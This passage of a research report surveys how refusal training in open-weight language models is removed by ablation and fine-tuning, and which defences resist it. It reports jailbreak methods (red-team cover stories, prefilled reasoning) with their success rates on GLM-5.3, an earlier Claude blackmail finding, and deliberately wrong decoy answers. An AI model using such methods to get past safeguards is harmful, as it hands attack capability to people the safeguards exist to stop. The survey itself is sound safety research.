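| Similar examples with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The small effect of the first set of examples is surprising, since every one showed the assistant behaving well in a situation much like the test. Examples that also showed the reasons worked much better. Examples of the assistant giving advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about 1/28 of the data, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement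 of how Claude should act, the rate was 19%.

Training on close copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. Training on the advice data improved both the test score and the results of an older version of those audits. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations without software tools. The behaviour the model learned there did not carry over to tasks where it could act. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

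Refusal training usually consists of examples of declining, so these results suggest one reason it might be narrow. They don't show whether values taught with reasons are harder to remove, because Kutasov and colleagues did not ablate their models or fine-tune them on harmful data. A model that can explain why blackmail is wrong might lose its refusals just as quickly as any other.

Other evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models trained on identical examples of good behaviour learned different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Documents about aligned and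 misaligned AI also led to similar scores on realistic tests. OpenAI calls these early negative results, and it used different documents and a different model from Anthropic's.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This concern applies to models with unmodified weights, so it would remain even if refusals became impossible to remove.

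### One layer among several

There is a good case that critics are wrong to fault refusal training for failing against someone who can rewrite the weights, because it was never meant to stop them. Developers train chat models to refuse so that people who type harmful requests do not get harmful answers. A company that runs its own model can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, so refusal is only one thin layer of its protection.

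For some open-weight models, refusal training was never much of an obstacle because a version without safety training was also available. Wei and colleagues give the availability of such a version of Llama 2 as one reason for publishing their method. Qi and colleagues found that this base version of the 7B model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests without any modification. Fine-tuning the chat version on harmful examples raised its rate from 1.5% to about 88%, which is only about 20 percentage points above the base model. The argument doesn't apply to a model whose developer releases only the safety-trained version.

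This view is right that losing refusals to a weight edit does not by itself mean the training failed. But the weakness in the opening tokens still matters, because attackers can sometimes exploit it without the weights. Nonsense strings and repeated sampling can get past the opening refusal, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic let customers write the beginning of Claude's answers. The view is also not very reassuring about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off the filters and has no account to lose, so refusal may be the only safeguard left.

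## Can refusals be made to survive tampering?

Developers can make refusals harder to remove. Some defences cut the success of ablation by more than three quarters in their designers' own tests, but retests by other researchers, mostly of defences against fine-tuning, have found much weaker protection. A defence also has to hold against everyone who downloads the model, because anyone who gets past it can publish the modified version.

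### Are newer models harder to strip?

The developer of one removal tool reports that ablation increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* with five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Young edited every model with several methods that remove estimated directions and one that adjusts the weights by optimisation. Each method had the same search budget and limit on how much it could change the model's replies to harmless requests.

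Young then measured residual refusal, the share of harmful requests a model still declines, on 972 held-out requests. The table gives the change in percentage points from the older model to the newer one, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Pair | Unedited | After direction-based edits | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
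| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The last two columns are not positive throughout, so newer models do not generally resist removal. The Mistral row is especially discouraging for developers, because the newer model refused 18 points more than its predecessor before editing but about as often afterwards.

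Much of the variation could be chance. The search for an edit has a random element, so Young repeated all ten edits of the small Qwen pair with a different random seed. Residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2, and the 14.2-point difference in the bottom row vanished. The standard deviation of a single run was about 9.2 points, which makes the standard deviation of the difference between two runs

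$$\sqrt{2}\times 9.2\approx 13.$$

A difference between two edited models must therefore exceed about 26 points to stand out from chance. Only 5 of the 16 single-method comparisons in the four larger pairs exceeded that threshold. The 36.9-point increase for OLMo, averaged over three methods, was the only one in the table that stood out under both ways Young modelled the random variation.

Even Olmo 3.1 lost almost all its refusals in a modified copy that someone else published. That copy refused 0.7% of the requests, compared with 10.8% for the best of Young's own versions, and lost almost no ability. Young's figures show how many refusals survive a limited search, so a more persistent editor may leave far fewer.

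The choice of requests can also reverse an audit's result. Young compiled 200 of the 972 requests, all for malicious code, and took the rest from public collections. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on the code requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public ones.

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* covers more models, using one ablation method with the same settings throughout. Its 24 models come from ten developers and range from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Ablation lowered their refusal rates by between zero and about 48 percentage points, and model size was a poor predictor of the drop. The rate fell by 38.9 points for Qwen3 8B, 1.4 for Qwen3 14B, and 22.8 for Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model.

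The researchers, from the security company Cracken AI, identify the method of safety training as the strongest predictor of how much a model loses. Models trained with direct preference optimisation lost a median of about 30 points, while those trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, typically lost between 5 and 8, although one of them, Qwen3 8B, was among the models that lost most. Every GRPO model in the study belongs to Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so the difference could be due to something else Alibaba does.

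Two Mistral models lost less than a point, but resistance to one edit is weak evidence of resistance to another. The researchers had aimed their edit at cybersecurity refusals, and they warn that a small loss may reflect a poor fit between edit and model instead of robust refusals. They add that other tools do remove these models' refusals. Young's results support this, since every method Young tried on Mistral Small 3.2, a close relative of one of the two, cut its refusals from 74% to below 30%. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that a Qwen3 model lost no refusals, yet one of Halloran's edits removed more than half of a Qwen3 model's refusals.

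### Measuring what is left

All these figures depend on which answers are counted as refusals. Young searched the answers for 33 stock refusal phrases and compared the counts with labels from WildGuard, a language model trained to classify answers.

In the 42 models from Young's main runs, the phrase search and WildGuard gave averages only half a point apart when the search covered the first 100 tokens, but for an individual model they typically differed by 7 points, in either direction. When the search covered whole answers, it found 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, mainly because disclaimers often appear late in long answers that otherwise comply.

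Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, compared such judges with people. They assembled 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories and labelled 7,040 answers from a range of models by hand. They scored each judge with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose a judge and a person each call 70% of answers refusals. If both labelled at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the answers. If they agree on 79%, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.5.

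Phrase matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and GPT-4o 0.79. Several much smaller models did slightly better than GPT-4o after training on some of the human labels. Llama 3 8B scored −0.51 when the researchers asked it to reason before judging, because it often refused to judge and they counted each refusal as a disagreement. Refusals can therefore hamper a judge model as well as an attacker model.

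WildGuard's better score comes from unedited models. Agreement between WildGuard and the phrase search fell from a kappa of 0.73 on those models to 0.39 on edited ones. Young had no human labels for the edited models, so it is unclear which method is more accurate there. WildGuard also comes from the developer of the OLMo models, whose training data include prompts from WildGuard's data set. With a second judge, the OLMo increase was 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so the shared origin does not explain much of it.

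As in Arditi and colleagues' tests, not every non-refusal was harmful. In Young's larger pairs, another classifier judged 75% of the edited models' non-refusals harmful. At that rate, a model that refuses 20% of requests gives harmful answers to 60%, not 80%. Xie and colleagues' definition can overstate refusals because it includes any answer without useful content, even gibberish. A model that an edit had broken would therefore appear to have kept its refusals.

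### Refusing without the refusal direction

One defence against ablation is to remove the refusal direction during safety training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tried this on three models. For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $y$, their training minimises

$$-q\,\log p(y\mid x,\text{direction removed})-(1-q)\,\log p(y\mid x),$$

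where $q$ is the probability of removing the direction at any given step. The model can reduce the first term only by using other signs that the request is harmful. Because the direction moves as the model learns, the researchers kept measuring it afresh. They also included harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

The table shows how often ablation got harmful answers from each model.

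| Model | Original | After ordinary refusal training | After training under ablation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column gives results from training on the same data without ablation. It shows that extra refusal examples account for little of the improvement in Llama and only part of it in the other two. MMLU scores changed by less than a point.

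The training also helped against prompt-based attacks, reducing PAIR's success rate against Llama 3 from 29.9% to 11.5%. Yu and colleagues had examined four ways of generating jailbreaks and found that successful ones moved the model's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the activations' component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This result extends what Arditi and colleagues had seen with one string in one small model, and it suggests that a defence against weight edits can be useful even for a model whose weights stay private.

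*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses a similar method but calculates the direction only once, before training, because the researchers found it unstable when recalculated during training. According to Young's review of defences, the method cut attack success by about 95%.

These tests favour the defence because they remove much the same direction that the training removed. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran a harder test on a related method of their own, which trains the model to make harmful answers unlikely after ablation. The method lowered the success rate of ablation on Llama 3.1 8B from 99% to 65%.

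Much of the difference between 10% and 65% may come from how successes were counted. Kuo and colleagues generally made many variations of the edit, 96 for a model of this size, and counted a request as answered if any variation got a harmful answer. Against a model with a different defence, one variation chosen at random succeeded on 4% of requests, while at least one of the 96 succeeded on 73%. This stricter count is more relevant for open weights, since nothing limits how many edits someone can try.

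### Refusals that are harder to locate

Other defences leave the model dependent on its usual refusal mechanism but try to keep attackers from finding and ablating it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains the model to answer each harmful request with a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then the ethical reasons for it. This is meant to spread the refusal signal beyond the opening tokens.

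Young reports that ablation lowered refusals by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary ones. Young also cites evidence from a small OLMo 2 model that ablation works less well when refusal openings are more varied. This might explain why Olmo 3.1 resists direction-based edits. The longer format may have drawbacks, because some topics are hard to introduce without giving a little help, and a judge that reads only the start of an answer could mistake the overview for compliance.

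*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) is meant to distort the measurement that ablation relies on, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. It adds signals that differ between the two kinds of request but play no part in refusal, so that they dominate this average difference.

Suppose activations have two numbers, and the model refuses when the first is high. On harmful requests, the part of the model that produces refusals adds (3, 0), and the decoy adds (0, 9). The measured difference is (3, 9), which points mostly along the second number. Removing that direction from the output of the part that produces refusals turns (3, 0) into (2.7, −0.9). That part's contribution to the first number falls by only a tenth, so the model will probably still refuse.

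Young describes a test on Llama 3 8B in which decoys cut the success rate of an automated ablation tool from 88.7% to 18%. However, decoys placed in the layers that produce refusals can disrupt ordinary refusals and leave some models more vulnerable than before. Young recommends testing defences built around the refusal direction against other kinds of edit, since a defence that corrupts one measurement may do nothing against an edit that does not use it.

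### Answers that are wrong on purpose

*Fool's Gold* (2026) accepts that refusals can be removed and tries to make the resulting answers useless. Its researchers collected dangerous requests that a model always refused, and obtained answers from a version of the model without refusals. They kept the answers that a judge considered correct and harmful. The model then wrote a false version of each, with the same tone, format and length but one crucial error, such as a wrong quantity, temperature or order of steps. Training made the model likely to give such false answers once someone had removed its refusals.

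Young writes that the method turns most answers to hazardous requests into these decoys. It amounts to a deliberate jailbreak tax, but the loss of accuracy is hidden because the false answers carry no disclaimer or other sign of error. A judge that checks only whether an answer looks harmful would still record a success. A red team that had removed the model's refusals to learn how dangerous it was would do the same, and so overestimate the danger. The errors could also hurt anyone who follows the answers, for example if a chemical procedure misstates a safety property.

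### Defences against further training

Fine-tuning does not depend on finding a direction, so defences against it work differently. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method known as TAR, which rehearses the attack. At each step, it makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will come out safer. If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights $\theta$ after a simulated attack $a$, the training minimises

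$$\mathbb E_a\big[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda L_{\text{useful}}(\theta),$$

where the first term is the average harm after an attack, the second is the loss of ordinary ability, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The paper describes TAR as the first method to withstand its battery of tests, and as proof that progress is possible.

Another method, SEAM, is meant to arrange the weights so that any update that makes harmful answers more likely also makes useful answers less likely. Training the refusals away should then damage the model.

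Such defences can be fragile even in their designers' own tests. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes a defence that interferes with the model's internal representations of harmful text, and reports an attack that defeated it. The result also depended on the random seed. Under the same training settings, the defence lasted three passes through the harmful data with one seed but failed within one pass with another.

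Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined both TAR and *Representation Noising* in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Young concludes from this work that developers easily overstate durability, because small changes to an attack's configuration can reverse the result. Kuo and colleagues cite it as evidence that these defences are brittle.

Kuo and colleagues retested five defences against fine-tuning, all on Llama 3.1 8B, subjecting each defended model to both fine-tuning and ablation. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded for two of the five defences, for Kuo and colleagues' own training under ablation, and for a combination.

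| Defence | After fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| Training under ablation | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and training under ablation | 43.0% | 67% |

Ablation still succeeded on 79% to 98% of requests against the defences designed to resist fine-tuning. Training under ablation helped against ablation but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining the two gave some protection against both, but the model still answered 43% or 67% of harmful requests, depending on the attack, which is too many for it to be safe in an attacker's hands.

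The figures for TAR are uncertain. In another experiment by Kuo and colleagues, with the same base model and benchmark, ablation succeeded against TAR only 26% of the time, not 83%. On HarmBench, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same search. TAR may therefore protect better than the table suggests, at least in the versions trained for some of the experiments.

The TAR model also scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so it may appear safer partly because it is less capable. Few developers would accept that loss of capability in a model they wanted people to use.

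A defence can work as described against one kind of tampering and still fail against others. When Hossain and colleagues added a defence called Booster to their test suite, they first checked it on Llama 2 7B. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, the defended model scored 0.03 for harmfulness, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary model. But none of the five specially protected models in their main tests withstood every kind of tampering.

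### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to control access to it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open weights will need methods that remove the knowledge instead. The most direct way is to avoid teaching it in the first place, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tries to do. It filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data and presents the result as a tamper-resistant safeguard.

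Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model instead of training the model to withhold it. If someone strips a filtered model of its refusals, it will comply but lack the knowledge to answer well, much as Carleo and colleagues' smallest model agreed to insert security flaws but usually failed. Restoring the ability is harder than unlocking what a model already knows, because someone must first obtain the missing material and then teach it to the model. Filtering cannot help with models that developers have already released, and it removes knowledge that doctors, safety officers and researchers might need.

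Filtering pretraining data does not by itself protect refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each pretrained on different data. One used only text that a classifier rated safe. Others added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, tags that marked harmful material, examples of refusals, or all three. The researchers gave each version 50 harmful requests before and after ablation.

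The version with filtering alone lost refusals under ablation. So did the version that added only the rewritten passages, although it had refused more harmful requests than any other version beforehand. The version with every ingredient still refused most of them and changed least. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining several kinds of safety training spreads the relevant signals through the model, making them harder to remove with a single edit. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but none of the six versions was trained that way, because the two with example refusals also had the filtering and rewritten passages. The model is also small, and the same recipe may not work in one a hundred times larger.

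Filtering training data suits subjects such as biological weapons, where the danger depends on specialist facts. It helps less against hate speech, fraud or jailbreak writing, which require little beyond fluent language and an understanding of people. A model without those abilities would be useless.

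## What harm can models without refusals do once they circulate?

Models without refusals can help people break into computers and plan violence, and nobody can recall them once others have copied them. How much harm they have done so far is less clear, because the best evidence of danger comes from controlled tests, and reports of real misuse seldom establish whether anyone had removed the refusals from the model involved.

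### Counting the copies

In July 2026, Stokel-Walker reported 6,500 or more models on Hugging Face with tags such as "uncensored", which uploaders choose themselves. A 2025 survey found 8,608 repositories by searching the same platform for safety-related keywords. The earlier count is larger, so the totals depend heavily on the search method and can't be used to measure growth. 10a Labs' monthly count of new models is better evidence that the supply is growing.

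The totals are also a poor measure of danger. Most of the models in the 2025 survey seem to have been small enough to run on consumer hardware, and small models often aren't capable enough to carry out the requests they no longer refuse. One modified copy of a leading model could be more dangerous than thousands of these.

Leading models are modified soon after release. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion parameters, at the end of August 2026. Vonk (2026) reports in a blog post, *Open weights, no brakes*, that modified versions were online within days. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, adds that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so most people who downloaded a modified copy could not run it.

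### Renting a model without refusals

People without the hardware to run such a model can use one hosted by a company. On the last day of August, an American start-up began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals ablated, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. The company says the model is for offensive security work, red-teaming and testing AI agents. It still blocks text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, and the model can't produce images or video.

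The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, also lists content moderation teams, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors as intended customers. The company offers them a way to set their own rules for the model and audit its use.

The red-teaming rationale is serious. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success depends heavily on its general capability, and few outside red teams could run a model of this size themselves. Unlike a download site, a host can also check who its customers are and cut off those who misuse the model. But this company advertises that it retains no data by default. That keeps a red team's work confidential, but it also leaves the company with less to examine if a customer turns out to be a criminal.

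商傳媒 quotes two critics of the business of selling models without refusals. The investor and podcaster Ejaaz Amahadeen fears a grey market in jailbroken models, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is alarmed that American companies are selling dangerous capabilities with no oversight.

### The tests of GLM-5.3

The most detailed evidence of risk comes from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares Z.ai's model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own.

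In one benchmark, the models had to turn a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a gap so small that it could easily be chance. In a second set of 100 tasks, drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 solved 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, solved none.

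The benchmark contains 41 flaws, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If GLM-5.3 made ten attempts at each flaw, its 50 successes in 410 attempts could mean that it exploited five flaws every time or most of them occasionally. The second possibility would be worse, because an attacker who can retry needs an exploit to work only once.

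Anthropic's staff also used the model as an attacker might. One researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour on it personally. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version of the model built an exploit from a known Chrome flaw with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing. The staff were security experts who knew where to direct the model and could recognise a useful result, so a beginner might not have got as far.

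#### Getting past the refusals

Fasano and colleagues then tested how well GLM-5.3's refusals held up in simulated attacks on critical systems. Vonk gives the results for three methods of overcoming the refusals, with 50 trials of each variant. Telling the model that it was in a red-team exercise made it comply 64% of the time. Writing the start of its reasoning for it, as if it had already decided to go ahead, raised this to 92%. After ablation, it complied every time.

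Fifty successes in fifty trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 94%. In a different test, the ablated model still refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, while the original had refused over 90%. The ablation did not lower the model's score on science questions. It took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. That is far more than the few dollars it takes on a small model, but it would hardly deter a criminal group.

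None of the same three methods worked on Claude. Claude refused the request that used the cover story, and the other two methods were impossible because customers cannot write the start of Claude's reasoning or edit its weights. Only the cover story result therefore compares how well the two companies trained their models to refuse.

The exploit tests and the refusal tests were separate, so they don't establish whether a model keeps its hacking skill after ablation. A model that keeps its scientific knowledge probably keeps this skill too, but ablation has sometimes damaged multi-step reasoning while leaving general knowledge intact, and building an exploit takes many steps.

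#### Other evaluators

Anthropic sells a closed model that competes with GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that Anthropic's conclusions suit it commercially. But other evaluators broadly agree about GLM-5.3's capability. In an assessment on 17 September, the US government's centre called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. On the browser benchmark, the centre scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the best American model at 100%. These figures are much higher than Anthropic's because the centre took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial exploits.

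The security company Irregular ran longer tests, in which GLM-5.3 had to carry out an attack in several stages. The model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it awkward for both attackers and red teams to use.

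The lead of closed models is also shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, an open-weight model will probably be able to do it within a year, and its users will be able to remove its refusals.

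### How much of the danger comes from removing refusals

An open-weight model may be dangerous without being modified. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even under public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step with no stated bad intent. A joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, likewise found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work.

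This makes sense because security researchers routinely build exploits, and their requests look the same as an attacker's. It also limits how much an attacker gains from removing refusals.

For an attacker who would otherwise have relied on the red-team cover story, removing GLM-5.3's refusals would raise its overall success rate from about 8% to 12%, because it would attempt all tasks instead of 64%. This estimate assumes that the model's results carry over from one test to the other and that it succeeds in 12% of the tasks it attempts. The gain is zero for exploit work that the model never refuses and largest for requests that are plainly malicious and hard to disguise.

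In biology, by contrast, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but more often, and in more detail, than American ones. Public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, which resembles the loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured. CAISI scored only compliance and detail, so a confident wrong answer would have counted as a dangerous one. It did not test an ablated version, and it describes its results as a lower bound because anyone running the model can remove the refusals.

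#### A benchmark of help for terrorists

Requests about terrorism are often hard to disguise, so removing refusals should matter more for them. A counter-terrorism organisation ran a pilot benchmark in July 2026 that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each test was a single question with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified.

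The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned about the danger and then supplied the material, which a search for stock refusal phrases could easily count as a refusal. Third parties had already removed refusals from two models in the sample, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The organisation also tested whether the answers gave a would-be attacker anything new. It ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded how much the models' answers added. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond the search results. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond those results.

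Most of those 15 models must have had their ordinary safeguards, since only two of the 27 had had their refusals removed. The stated reason for a request also made a large difference, with models complying with 17% of requests that declared a harmful purpose and 42% of technically identical requests presented as research. Someone willing to lie could therefore get part of what a modified model offers from an ordinary one. Modified models still complied far more often than that, and the difference probably matters most for explosives, where ordinary models refused about 80% of questions.

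A terrorist would need a model that is capable as well as compliant. Two modified models are too few to show whether their help was as good as that of capable models that had kept their refusals. Each model gave roughly 90 answers across 26 kinds of misuse, which leaves little data on any one kind.

### From tests to incidents

Criminals use open-weight models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and the centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

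The report is weak evidence about refusal removal. Many cheap open models will do hacking work unmodified, as GLM-5.2 did, and someone with stolen access to a closed model has not removed its refusals. But the attackers evidently found enough models that complied.

Records of violence have a similar limitation. The organisation behind the terrorism benchmark has logged more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The attackers might have gone ahead without AI, so the number of deaths doesn't measure how much harm it added. The total also doesn't distinguish between modified models and ordinary ones.

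Some of the best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involved a closed model. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two cases reported by Anthropic, an extortion campaign and an espionage operation that both used Claude. Anthropic could describe them in detail because the attackers used its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have seen the conversations, and investigators might never have learned which model was involved. Public cases therefore understate the misuse of open models compared with closed ones.

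The most prominent sceptical argument comes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. In October 2026 he wrote that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (reported in Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

The more likely a serious attack is to have been discovered already, the more the absence of known attacks weakens the case that these models do harm. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that such attacks were happening, and an 80% chance that they would have been discovered by then if so, should lower the first estimate to 17%. If the chance of discovery was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to 47%. For the first month, 10% seems closer to the truth than 80%, because attacks take time to prepare and discover, and it is difficult to trace one to a particular model running on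 private hardware. The absence of known attacks will become stronger evidence if it lasts for years.

### What a ready-made copy adds

The useful measure is what researchers call marginal risk, meaning the risk these copies add compared with a world without them. A modified model adds little risk if the people who misuse it could have managed almost as well with an ordinary model, a search engine or their own attempt at removing refusals.

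It is increasingly realistic for attackers to remove a model's refusals themselves. A popular removal tool needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Deleting every modified small model from public sites would therefore barely hinder a determined attacker. The computer scientist Alan Woodward accepts this but still sees a difference between criminals stripping models for themselves and a platform distributing them to everyone. He told Stokel-Walker that a platform's collection of such models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

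A ready-made copy of a small model with its refusals removed saves a few minutes of work. For a model the size of GLM-5.3, it saves over a thousand dollars and reduces the expertise needed, and if the copy is hosted, the customer doesn't need to find a data centre either. Ready-made access therefore makes the most difference for the most capable models, and commercial hosting makes more difference than downloads do.

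People who could not have removed refusals themselves gain the most from ready-made access. This is somewhat reassuring for hacking, since someone who can't follow two lines of instructions will probably struggle to use an exploit. It is less reassuring for violence, because a lone person with little technical skill may need only information and encouragement. Sceptics about AI and terrorism argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. A modified model on a private computer fits that description fairly well, and no company can cut off access to it by closing an account.

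Saxe, a security researcher, argues that private agents could help criminals at many stages of their work, even though much of the criminal economy has no single bottleneck that AI could remove. One person could manage a team of agents while they broke into a network and spread through it. The model's privacy matters as much as its lack of refusals, because an attacker who gets a closed model to help by using a good cover story still risks losing the account halfway through.

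#### Gains for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic told the browser's maintainers about the flaws that its researcher found with GLM-5.3. Selected defenders had earlier used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

These examples show that a capable model is useful, but they are weaker support for removing its refusals. If GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit, neither an attacker nor a defender gained anything on that task from an ablated copy. The defensive case for removal is strongest for work that ordinary models decline, such as writing a realistic malicious prompt for a chatbot test or summarising violent evidence for a court.

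An article in Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should focus on tightening security instead. The British finding that good practice would have stopped nearly all recent attacks supports this for hacking. But the advice does not apply to every kind of harm, because there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect a crowd from a bomb.

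#### The people who made removal possible

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a widely used removal tool, calls safety training "censorship" and rejects the idea that removing it makes a model malicious. "It turns a model into an answering machine," Weidmann told Stokel-Walker. That fairly describes how ablation changes a model's willingness to answer, and it fits the finding that models fine-tuned to comply do not become broadly misaligned. But whether such a model is safe to distribute depends on what people ask it and how good its answers are.

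Andrew Arditi, who with colleagues established the single refusal direction, said "I honestly feel a bit torn" about whether platforms should allow models without refusals. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called them "certainly problematic", though CrowdStrike sells protection against the threats he describes.

### Platform rules, licences and law

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether the ban covers a model with its refusals removed, because such a model may be able to do all three without being designed to.

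Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that an AI model can contain objectionable content, as a video or a document can, but is also an open-ended tool that a moderator cannot judge simply by looking at it. A platform must rely mostly on the uploader's description, and a rule about purpose gives uploaders a reason to word that description carefully.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same maker, which users must accept terms to download, as well as models that other makers advertise for attacks. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only that one. Removing a model because of how it is marketed may discourage people from advertising to criminals, but it doesn't make the remaining copies any less capable.

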